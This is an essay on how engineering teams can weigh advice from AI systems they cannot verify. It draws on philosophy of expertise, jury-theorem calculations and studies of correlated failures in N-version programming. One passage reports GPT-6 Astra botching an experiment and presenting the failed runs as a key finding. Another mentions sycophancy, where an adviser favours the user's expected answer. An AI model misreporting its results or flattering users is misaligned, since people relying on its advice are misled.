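# Using AI agents as advisers on engineering decisions that a team cannot judge for itself

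## What does it mean for a technical team to take advice it cannot check?

Software developers and other engineers now consult large language models, the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude, on many of their technical decisions. They ask which database to use, how to divide a program into parts, or why a service keeps failing. Often they ask because nobody on the team knows the subject, so nobody there can assess the answer either.

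An *adviser* here is an AI system that people ask for a recommendation, which they can then follow or reject. A *panel* is several advisers, or several runs of one adviser, that receive the same question. A *novice* is someone who lacks the knowledge to assess an answer in a given field, however skilled they are in others. *Deference* means accepting a recommendation because of who or what gave it, without assessing the reasons for it. The term is not a criticism, since patients defer to surgeons and are usually right to do so.

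### What developers ask

*Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 291 ChatGPT conversations about software design that developers shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. The conversations contained 376 design tasks. In about a third of the tasks, the developer began by asking for knowledge, such as what a design concept means, and in 30% by asking for code. In 24%, the developer began by describing a problem and asking for a recommended design. The developer began by presenting their own design and asking ChatGPT to find its flaws in only 14%.

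The conversations about design patterns, which are standard, named solutions to recurring problems, took a median of two exchanges. Those about a system's overall architecture took a median of eleven, and none ended after a single exchange. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each answer depends on the particular project.

They also surveyed 65 practitioners in June 2025. Nine named help with choosing technology as a benefit, especially when the technology was unfamiliar. One of them worked at a company with a very old set of tools and credited GPT with helping to select new ones. A team choosing unfamiliar technology this way is very nearly in the position of one that cannot judge the advice it gets. However, developers chose which conversations to share, the survey drew only 65 replies from 1,130 invitations, and even the newest conversation is almost two years old.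 The data are a fair guide to the kinds of question developers bring, but a poor guide to how well today's advisers answer.

### Why bad advice stays hidden

The same AI system can also act as an agent that writes code, runs it and changes settings. The result either works or fails, and even someone who could not have written the code can see within seconds if it does not run. The team cannot test advice by running it, because advice is only a statement about what they should do.

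The difference between checking code and checking advice is one of degree, because code that runs can still be wrong. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) cites earlier studies in which users took the fact that a program ran as a sign that it was correct. But a faulty program has many chances to fail visibly, such as by crashing, failing a test or putting an absurd total on an invoice, while a faulty recommendation may have only one, long after the team has taken the advice and when half the system depends on it.

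In an essay for O'Reilly, the technical publisher, software architects write that feedback on architectural decisions takes years. They argue that AI has made this problem worse by making software faster to build. A questionable design used to take months to build, and someone usually noticed the problem sometime in the second month. Now a team can have the design running in a week and then live with it for years. The architects write from experience and give no data, but their argument fits a point that Wang and colleagues take from earlier research, that architectural decisions become hard to revise once a system has grown.

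In an invented example, a team of four runs booking software on a single server with PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. The team must decide whether to keep that server for next year's load or move to a distributed database, which spreads the data over several machines. Nobody on the team has run either kind of database at scale. They ask three AI systems, and two answer that the server will not be enough, while the third answers that it will.

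Suppose the team goes with the two and moves. The migration takes some months, and the new database holds up. The team will probably never learn whether the old server would have coped, since nobody is going to put next year's load on it. If the team had stayed and been wrong, it would have known by the first busy weekend, from an outage with a clear cause. A needless move, however, leaves the team with software that is somewhat more expensive to run and slower to change, and nobody has any particular reason to trace that back to an answer from an AI system.

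### Three situations that look alike

When a team reports that it "can't check" an answer, it may mean quite different things.

The team may not understand the advice. Suppose an adviser recommends sharding the bookings table by customer and warns about transactions that cross shards. Unless someone knows that sharding means splitting a table's rows between machines, the team cannot describe what it would be agreeing to. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the adviser will explain on request, as often as needed.

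The team may also understand the answer but have no way of telling whether it is true. Everyone can understand "Your server will run out of capacity at about three times your present traffic," but nobody on the team knows whether the right figure is three or ten. Further explanation helps much less here, because it mostly adds more claims that the team can't judge. Philosophers use the term *epistemic dependence* for holding a belief when only someone or something else has, or can assess, the reasons for it.

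Or the team may be able to check the advice but not have the time. One of the four team members knows how to load-test a copy of the server, but the work would take a week and the hosting contract is up for renewal on Friday.

These situations look the same from the outside, because in each one the team did what the adviser recommended. The team itself can easily confuse them too. People who have just had sharding explained to them have made real progress in understanding it, but they may mistake this for progress towards knowing whether to shard. A shortage of time is partly a choice, since a manager who thinks the decision important enough can extend the contract by a month, but an extra month would not by itself help a team that has no idea what to measure.

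### Good engineers are novices too

This problem affects professionals as well as beginners. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who practise "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI system and judging the result mainly by running it. A third had no programming background, a third had done some coursework or small projects, and a third were professionals. All three groups generally found the code useful but often flawed, though they dealt with the flaws differently. About 45% of the professionals reported always checking AI-written code before using it, and the only people who reported never checking had no programming background. The less experienced were also more inclined to respond to an error by prompting again than by looking for the cause, and they reported more difficulty understanding the code when something broke.

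So people generally know that the answers may be wrong, but they learn to find out which ones are wrong with experience. The respondents were describing their own habits, and the groups are not sharply separated. Of the 96 respondents whom the researchers could match to an earlier screening questionnaire, 25 had placed themselves in a different group about four weeks before.

The survey compared people by general programming experience. It did not compare specialists inside and outside their specialty, but there is good reason to expect the same split there. The architects writing for O'Reilly believe that people learn to judge trade-offs by making decisions and living with the consequences, or at least by watching an experienced person do so, and that reading supplies only the vocabulary. If they are right, a developer who has spent ten years building excellent booking pages has learned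 very little from that work about when a database server will fail. The developer has a professional's caution but, on this question, is not much better able than a beginner to act on it.

Being a novice is a matter of degree, and always relative to a field. The four people in the example can check a little more than a complete novice could, because they can read technical documentation and can take a measurement once somebody has told them what to measure.

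### Facts, forecasts and priorities

"Move to a distributed database" sounds like one claim. It contains several, and they differ in who could know them.

Some parts of the recommendation are factual claims, such as how many bookings a minute a PostgreSQL server of a given size can handle, or whether a given distributed database supports the features the booking code relies on. Documentation or a measurement can settle these today, even if nobody on the team knows where to look. Other parts are forecasts, such as predictions that traffic will triple by next summer and that the migration will take four months. Nobody knows these yet, though some people are better placed to guess than others. The whole recommendation also depends on priorities, such as how many failed bookings on a Saturday the company would accept to avoid four months of building nothing new. The team and the people it answers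 to have to set these priorities, because no expert, human or artificial, can look them up.

Taking the recommendation apart in this way leaves less that the team cannot judge for itself. The four know little about the limits of database servers, but their sales colleagues probably know more than any adviser about how the business will grow, and the team decides its own priorities. Separating the parts may also explain why the three advisers disagreed. The two that favoured moving may have assumed that traffic would grow fivefold, and the third that it would double. All three might then agree about PostgreSQL, and the two-to-one split would only reflect different guesses at a sales forecast that the team never supplied.

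The O'Reilly essay makes a related distinction between "how" questions and "should" questions. Documentation, open-source code and a decade of blog posts have settled how to set up a given safeguard between two services, and language models have been trained on all of this material. Whether to have two services at all depends on facts that are not in any training data, such as the operations team having only three people or a recent freeze on cloud spending. The architects conclude that AI can list the trade-offs but cannot weigh them.

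That claim goes too far, because a team can type its headcount and budget into the prompt, and an adviser can then take them into account. (The essay also ends by recommending its authors' own course in architectural judgement, so they benefit if such judgement is scarce.) The problem is that a novice does not know which local facts matter. It is generally true that a distributed database can survive the loss of a machine and can grow by adding more. But for a team of four with nobody on call at night, more machines may mean more overnight failures that nobody is there to fix. Or suppose that most of the load on the booking server comes from one badly written report that runs every hour. The remedy would then be to rewrite the report, and the question about next year would look different. No adviser can infer that from a prompt that leaves the report out, and the team would think to mention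 it only if it already suspected that a report can put so much load on a server.

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, eight of the 65 practitioners complained that the answers depend heavily on context, and one warned that output can become "completely unusable" when context is missing. All eight had more than five years of experience. The researchers caution against generalising from groups this small, but people who know a field are more likely to notice that an answer has left something out.

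### How capable advisers are at the end of 2026

A team could ignore advice from a poor source, but current AI advisers are far from poor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has been testing leading models on the work of its own staff. In the October round, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models made one attempt at each of eleven tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research on data centres. They had about as much context as a new employee would get and no human help. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on a newer set of six, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. On every task, all six fell short of the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A high rank on such an index therefore does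 not guarantee that a model's work would pass an employer's own review.

"None on any task" sounds harsher than it is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains in its summary of the October round that Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could already do it acceptably most of the time. The remaining tasks are the ones that are still hard. Even so, the two leaders of that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on average met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. The tasks also call for finished work in one go, whereas a team consulting an adviser can ask further questions, and no task resembles a choice between databases. The pattern of strengths probably does carry over. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement, and the database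 decision involves both.

Mollick (2026) used Fable 5.2 before its release and judges it more favorably in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as AI that would match most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer, and says the model is "almost" there. Its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

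It presumably also makes them harder for a novice to spot. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues recognised the flaw in the set-up because designing such experiments is their job. A reader from another field would have taken the 22% as a clear result about the models.

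## When is it reasonable to accept an answer one cannot judge?

This question is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Much of the modern debate goes back to *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), which argues that it is often rational for laypeople to believe something because they rely on experts, even though they do not have the experts' reasons.

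John Hardwig's essay opens with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* quotes his view that trying to look into all of these himself would lead to "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". Deferring to people who know more is the better choice, although it means giving up some intellectual autonomy.

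The four developers with the booking server are in the position Hardwig describes. A week of reading would give them only a crude opinion of their own about distributed databases. His argument gives them a reason to defer to whoever knows more, but it does not help them find out who that is.

### Having reasons to trust without having the expert's reasons

Hardwig later called the layperson's trust "blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that a layperson can lack the expert's reasons for a claim and still have good reasons to think the expert has some. For example, a patient who cannot read a scan may know that the radiologist has read thousands and is rarely wrong.

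Reasons of this sort can also count against a source. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone nearby describing the cars that pass. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He can then doubt them without knowing anything about cars. An adviser is in much the same position if it predicts when the booking server will run out of capacity without having seen any measurements from it, and the team can notice this without knowing anything about databases.

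Goldman mainly considers a harder case, in which two apparent experts disagree and a novice must decide which to believe. He assumes the novice cannot become an expert before the decision is due. The booking team has a version of this problem because its three advisers split two to one.

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into *esoteric* ones, whose truth a novice cannot assess, and *exoteric* ones, whose truth a novice can. Some esoteric statements use terms that the novice does not know, while others are in plain language but the novice still cannot tell whether they are true. A statement can also move from one group to the other. Goldman imagines a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only someone with the right training can assess it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to.

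### Five kinds of evidence about an adviser

Goldman, writing about human experts, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to assess rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by qualified people (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources of information and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Goldman's five kinds of evidence all change when the expert is an AI system, some much more than others.

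Arguments are hard for a novice to use because he cannot judge most of the premises or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that the novice can sometimes judge the experts' performance instead, by seeing which of them has an answer to every objection, though he warns that a skilled debater can look better informed than he is. A team can also learn very little from the length and detail of an AI adviser's case, because the adviser can write three pages in favour of a migration and three more against it in a minute or so. A consultant who writes three pages has at least spent an afternoon on them. The AI adviser's arguments are still useful where they rest on premises the team can check, such as an assumed growth rate that its sales colleagues can confirm or correct.

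A fluent argument can also give a false impression of what the adviser knows. Goldman calls people experts in a weak sense if they know the evidence in a field and what its leading figures think of that evidence. Experts in the strong sense must also have mostly true answers to the field's main questions. An adviser that can summarise what database engineers have written on both sides of a question has shown only that it is an expert in the weak sense.

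The booking team relied on agreement when it counted two votes against one. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no weight, however many of them there are. The weight of the two votes therefore depends on how often the advisers make the same mistakes.

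For AI systems, benchmark scores take the place of degrees and accreditation. Goldman treats a human credential as another form of agreement, since the people who award it vouch that the holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. An exam tests only a small part of that, but somebody who can pass a hard exam in database administration can usually do much of the rest of the job too. A high benchmark score is weaker evidence that a model can do the rest of the job, as Epoch AI found when it tried the leading models on its own staff's work.

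*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) adds that academic benchmarks tend to measure narrow things, such as how often a model refuses a request, and that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework". It proposes turning the way specialists reason about an answer into written standards, which AI judges can apply to large numbers of answers. In a first trial, on AI reporting of news, these judges matched the consensus of human experts on the quality of the sources and the neutrality of the responses. A similar scheme for database advice would give the booking team something closer to a real credential, but database specialists would first have to write the standards, and the team would then be relying on those specialists.

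An adviser's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of papers with drug-company sponsors. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts AI systems' freedom from social and economic pressures in their favour. That is true of the model, which earns nothing from its advice, but the company that trained it may gain a great deal. Google, for example, makes the Gemini models and sells Spanner, a distributed database.

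A commercial motive is not evidence that a model's recommendations favour its maker's products, and figures about cancer research cannot show that they do. But a team can allow for the possibility with little effort. When an adviser recommends something its maker sells, the team can put the same question to an adviser whose maker does not sell a competing product, and look for support from outside both companies.

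Other biases have nothing to do with money. Goldman thinks a bias is especially hard for a novice to detect when a whole field has it, because the other experts and the people who award credentials share it. If most published writing about distributed databases came from companies large enough to need one, every adviser that learned from it might share a bias towards them. An AI adviser may also show *sycophancy*, a tendency to favour the view its user seems to hold. A team hints at the answer it expects when it asks, "Should we move to a distributed database before our server falls over?"

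Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge when it is made often becomes one that novices can check later. For example, someone who doesn't understand air conditioning can still tell that a repaired unit is blowing cold air again. His account includes two safeguards. The correct answer should be hard to reach by luck, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the system should recover faster than it would have without treatment.

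The booking decision has neither safeguard. "Move or stay" has only two answers, so a coin flip would be right half the time, and there is no identical company that stayed on its old server for comparison. Track records of AI systems also go out of date quickly. Epoch, for example, tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. Goldman allows the reputation of proven experts to pass to the people they train, and a team makes a similar assumption when it expects a new version of a model to answer the same kind of question as well as the last one did.

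### Does choosing an expert take an expert?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people use them all the time, but denies that a novice who is really in doubt can use them well. A well-prepared lobbyist will outshine a genuine expert in debate. To weigh agreement among experts, the novice has to know whether they were suitably independent of one another, and what counts as suitable differs by field. If the novice asks a third party to appraise the experts, they still have to decide which third party to trust. In long public disputes, both sides have people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of having been bought.

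Levy argues that each of these judgements takes knowledge of the field. He compares a novice who attempts them to an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert in one field who judges questions in another. Trespassers are usually unreliable, and a novice has even less relevant knowledge. The comparison fits a software team more closely, because its members are experts in a related field and may feel qualified to say which of two arguments about databases is better.

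On Levy's account, people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust that they already have. Two teams may check credentials equally carefully, but each will come to trust the models praised by the source it already trusts, whether that is Epoch's tests or a vendor's blog. After critics read him as a radical sceptic, Levy replied in *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts and can be rational in accepting it, but that Goldman's criteria do not supply the foundation for it.

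The objection is weakest where a novice can see the result. Levy grants that a customer can sensibly choose between two mechanics by their record of repairs, though he points out that even this record covers little. If the new brake pads work, the mechanic evidently knows how to fit them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Finding out whether a mechanic replaces pads too often would require a large sample of drivers, assigned to mechanics at random.

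A team can judge some technical advice by its results. Suppose a booking service crashes every night, an adviser recommends a configuration change, and the crashes stop. After fifteen such repairs to different faults, the team has a track record it can assess with very little expertise. It can still misread a case, because a fault sometimes goes away by itself, and a larger memory allowance may only postpone the next crash by a month. The team learns less from the result when the adviser recommends moving to a distributed database before the old server has failed. If the new system runs well, the adviser can evidently plan a migration, but the team still does not know whether the move was necessary. A good record on crashes would not show whether the adviser recommends too many migrations.

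Levy also argues that track records rarely settle the disputes that matter, because a dispute with a clear and public record would already be over. He is thinking of controversies like the one over climate change, where some participants work hard to confuse the evidence. But a team's question may be only a few days old and still open simply because nobody has taken a measurement. His pessimism therefore applies to the question of whether to migrate, since a migration can go well even if it was unnecessary. It applies much less to the smaller factual claims behind the advice, such as how many bookings a minute the present server can process.

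### Expert or instrument?

Goldman's questions are about people, and some philosophers doubt that an AI system is enough like a person for them to make sense. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, denies that we should treat human experts and AI systems alike just because a layperson cannot see how either reaches its conclusions. Boisseau is criticising the common argument by analogy that both are "black boxes" and so deserve the same blind trust.

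Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They find Boisseau's objections to the analogy unsuccessful, and add that AI is an unusual case in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other.

The answer affects what a team should ask. Someone who buys a thermometer wants to know over what range it has been checked, and against what, rather than the reasons for its readings. *Of Opaque Oracles* takes this approach to AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. Inkeri Koskinen had argued that such systems create a problem for accounts of science that rest on trust between researchers, because nobody understands the system well enough for others to trust them about all of it. *Of Opaque Oracles* responds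 that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2 without that kind of trust. They need compelling evidence that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, gathered properly by trustworthy researchers.

This works for proteins because laboratories can determine many structures independently and compare them with the predictions. There is no comparable set of correct answers for which database a particular company of four developers should run next year. Yet the adviser answers that question much as an expert would, by giving reasons and responding to follow-up questions. Majszak and Sartori's position seems right for such a system. The team has reason to ask what the model has been tested on, as it would with an instrument, and what assumptions the recommendation depends on, as it would with a consultant.

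*Experts or Authorities?* argues that an AI system cannot have genuine expertise, because expertise requires a kind of understanding that these systems lack. It allows that a person who successfully uses an AI system can form, together with it, a "hybrid" agent that counts as an expert. This plausibly describes a database engineer working with a good model, but it is harder to see how it would apply to a team whose human members know nothing about the subject, since they could not supply the understanding either.

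### How much weight an authority deserves

Once a team is satisfied that an adviser is reliable, it still has to decide what to do with its own opinion. Lange starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, in which an authority is someone who is in a substantially better position on a given subject than the person asking, is able and prepared to help, and is correctly recognised as such by that person. Because the comparison is with the person asking, the standard can be quite low. A model that would fall short of Epoch's expectations for an employee might still be an authority on databases for people who have never run one at scale.

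The most demanding view of deference is *preemption*, on which the authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces Linda Zagzebski's version of it to Joseph Raz. Thomas Grundmann states the view particularly strongly. Once laypeople discover what an authority believes on some question, he says, their own reasoning about it "is to be bracketed" (quoted in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, 2023). Hardwig thought that people lose some of their autonomy when they defer. Zagzebski disagrees and holds that believing on authority follows from governing one's own beliefs conscientiously.

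The main support for preemption is the *track-record argument*. Suppose that on a certain kind of two-way choice an adviser is right 80% of the time and the team 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. Only the adviser is right in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases, and only the team in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, so they disagree in 44%. When they disagree, the adviser is right about 73% of the time (32 out of 44). If the team overrules the adviser merely because it disagrees, it swaps a 73% chance of being right for a 27% chance. A team that always follows the adviser will be right 80% of the time, and sometimes following its own judgment instead will lower that figure unless it can pick out cases where it is more likely than the adviser to be right.

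The team's own opinion is still useful. With the same numbers, an answer that the team and the adviser agree on has about an 86% chance of being right (48 cases out of 56). A team that ignored its own view would assume 80% every time, and so could not tell its safer decisions from its riskier ones. The team may also be able to tell when the 80% does not apply. For example, it may know that one badly written report causes most of the load on the server, while the adviser does not. The 80% comes from questions where the adviser had the important facts.

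This last possibility is close to Lange's first objection to preemption. Any authority can overlook something that a layperson knows, and he thinks the general success of AI makes people assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. He also argues that a bad source is harder to escape when it is an AI, because it does not show signs of failure such as hesitation. Finally, he objects that people who give up their own reasons may get none in return, since many systems supply only an output. The last two objections fit an image classifier better than a current language model, whose output will include doubts and reasons on request. But a novice will find those doubts and reasons as hard to assess as the answer.

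Lange defends a *total-evidence view*, on which the AI system's answer joins the user's own reasons and may outweigh them but does not replace them. The user defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders that deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
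- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

### When the team has nothing to add

If a team has no relevant reasons, preemption and the total-evidence view lead to the same result, because the team has nothing to set aside or to add to the adviser's answer. If the 60% in the example were 50%, the accuracy of a coin, the adviser would be right 80% of the time whether or not the team agreed with it. Lange grants that preemption is particularly compelling for a layperson who has no prior beliefs or reasons on the matter.

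Agreement between the two theories does not help such a team much, because both assume the team has already recognised a reliable authority. A novice can get the 80% only from the kinds of evidence that Goldman lists and Levy doubts. Nearly every team also has some relevant reasons. The booking team has its sales forecasts, its headcount and the hourly report, even if it does not yet see that the report matters.

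Some of Lange's conditions are harder for a novice to apply than others. Anyone can notice that advisers disagree. For the booking team, that condition held as soon as the third adviser answered, provided the three are about equally reliable. But a team that keeps asking more advisers will probably find a dissenter on most difficult questions, so under a strict reading it could hardly ever defer. For the condition about validation, the team would need to learn whether anyone has tested its advisers on decisions about server capacity, which a high coding score does not show. A novice can see recurring errors only if somebody has reported them or they have shown up in the results. The condition about independent reasons is the hardest to apply, because people can know a fact without realising that it is a reason.

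Even when one of these conditions clearly holds, the team must still decide by Friday whether to renew its contract. If it does not defer to the advisers who recommend moving, it still favours the other adviser, who recommended staying on the old server. The track-record argument is also limited because it compares the adviser only with the team's own guess. A real team has other options, such as extending the contract for a month to test the server or paying a database specialist for a day. If the decision is easy to reverse, the team can reasonably follow an adviser that is better than a guess. Before a four-month migration, it is worth spending some time or money on the alternatives.

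Lange expects that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. He requires sustained accuracy in the relevant field, a mechanism for continuously checking reliability, and a way for users to tell that one of his conditions holds. In his view, narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come close. Models have become far more capable since he wrote, but a better model does not by itself meet the last two requirements, which concern the checks around a system.

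*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) sets a similar standard for high-stakes professional work. A system must be accurate, and its users must be able in practice to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of its output. On a strict reading, neither an AI system nor a surgeon could meet this condition for a novice, because the novice lacks the ability it requires. The paper also draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's more modest idea that a good informant needs competence and some detectable sign of it, and a novice can reasonably ask for both.

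In *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), Arnon Keren distinguishes expertise from authority. Expertise covers a whole field, whereas authority concerns a particular question and depends on how well-founded the expert's belief about it is. A database engineer with twenty years' experience who has never looked at the booking server is an expert, but has little authority on whether it will last another year. The same engineer has a good deal more after an afternoon with its logs.

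The distinction matters for AI advisers because most of the evidence about them, including benchmarks and general reputation, concerns expertise. An adviser's authority on the booking question depends partly on whether it was given the server's load at busy times, the growth forecast, and some indication of where the load comes from. The team wrote the prompt, so it can check which of these it supplied without knowing anything about databases.

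## How much does agreement among several AI systems prove?

The usual argument for asking several advisers goes back to the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If every voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is more reliable than any one voter, and it comes closer to certainty as the group grows.

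A panel of AI advisers may fail to meet any of the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem. The question may have more than two answers, or no answer that is simply correct. The advisers may each be more likely to be wrong than right on the question, in which case a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely. Or their votes may not be independent, meaning here that learning one adviser got the question wrong makes it more likely that the next one did too.

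### What three votes are worth

The booking team can frame its decision as a yes-or-no question about whether the current server will handle next year's load. Nobody has measured how often AI advisers are right about such questions, so the figures that follow are assumptions. Suppose each adviser is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, and the team initially thinks yes and no are equally likely.

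If the three advisers are independent, all of them are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases, and all of them are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. They therefore agree in 37% of cases, and when they do, the chance that they are right is 34.3/37, or 93%. For a unanimous panel of K advisers, each right with probability p, the same steps give

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K)

The actual vote was two to one. The chance that two particular advisers are right and the other is wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 14.7%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 6.3%. The majority is therefore right in 14.7 / (14.7 + 6.3) = 70% of such cases. A single adviser would be right just as often, because one vote for moving and one against cancel out. Under these assumptions only the margin counts, so an 8–6 vote is as strong evidence as two advisers who agree.

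The result also depends on the even starting odds. Suppose the team learned that only one in five companies of its size outgrows its server within a year. Each vote for moving multiplies the odds that the server will fall short by 7/3, and each vote against divides them by 7/3. A two-to-one vote for moving therefore turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 7 to 12, or a 37% chance, so staying is still the better bet.

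The advisers' accuracy matters too. If the one that recommended staying is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time, there is a 62% chance that the one is right and the other two are wrong.

### When the advisers share an answer

Now suppose that half the time the three advisers all give the same answer, perhaps one they learned from the same widely copied article, and that this answer is right 70% of the time. The other half of the time they answer independently, as before. Each adviser on its own is still right 70% of the time.

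The panel is now unanimous and right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 34.3% = 52.15% of cases. It is unanimous and wrong in 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7% = 16.35%. The advisers therefore agree in 68.5% of cases, and a unanimous answer is right 52.15/68.5, or 76%, of the time.

| Vote of the three advisers | How often, if independent | Chance the majority is right | How often, if half the answers are shared | Chance the majority is right |
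|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 37% | 93% | 68.5% | 76% |
| Two to one | 63% | 70% | 31.5% | 70% |

Unanimous answers have become nearly twice as common, but each is little stronger evidence than one adviser's answer. A unanimous vote looks the same from either kind of panel, so the team cannot tell from a single one which kind it has.

Goldman's test for whether agreement adds weight can be written as a ratio: how likely the second adviser is to agree if the first is right, divided by how likely it is to agree if the first is wrong. For independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. In the half-shared panel it is 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3. When the ratio is exactly 1, Goldman calls the second adviser a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first, and its agreement adds nothing. This can happen even if the second adviser agrees with the first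 only 40% of the time, or is a reliable source in its own right, as long as it is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

Advisers can also be wrong together without any common source, because some questions are harder than others. Three independent advisers might each be right 95% of the time on one half of a set of questions and 45% on the other half. Each averages 70%, but when all three agree, their answer is right only 85% of the time overall and about 35% of the time on the hard half. A team that knows only its advisers' average score cannot tell which half its question belongs to.

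### Good panels often look divided

AI advisers can often disagree even when their majority is almost always right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a panel of ideal, independent advisers would look split to someone who sees only the votes, where a split means at least two advisers on each side. With 20 advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but the user sees a split in about 61% of them.

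As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, and which does so faster depends on p, the advisers' accuracy. Each added adviser multiplies the chance of a near-unanimous panel by roughly p, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)). These two factors are equal when p is 4/5. At that accuracy or higher, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. At lower accuracies, a split eventually becomes more likely, and at 70% this happens once the panel reaches 14 advisers.

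So the booking team's two-to-one vote is not a sign that something went wrong. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would disagree 63% of the time. The split still affects how likely the majority is to be right. A panel of 14 such advisers has a 94% chance of a correct majority before anyone sees the votes, but the chance falls to about 84% if the vote is 8–6, so a user is right to trust the panel less at that point.

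The calculation may be more useful for detecting dependence among advisers. A panel that disagrees much less often than independent advisers would has what Sasahara and colleagues call a "dissent deficit". If the deficit remains after the team allows for easy questions and unequal advisers, it is evidence that the advisers depend on one another. If the same three systems hardly ever differ on thirty hard questions, the team should probably count them as fewer than three independent advisers.

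### Programs that failed together

Engineers tested the independence assumption on human work forty years ago. Designers of some safety-critical systems had begun to run two or more separately written programs side by side and compare the outputs, expecting different programmers to make different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million more.

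The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults came from the problem itself. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis occurred at both. Knight and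 Leveson had studied one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and concluded only that a voting system of this kind may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that voting is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Combining five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faults arose because many programs computed the circle that runs through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle.

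Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. The improvement came mainly from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group of three. There was almost no gain among programs that were poor but not extreme outliers, since the count at the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419. A majority vote in a group of three removes a mistake only if just one member makes it.

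### How often language models make the same mistake

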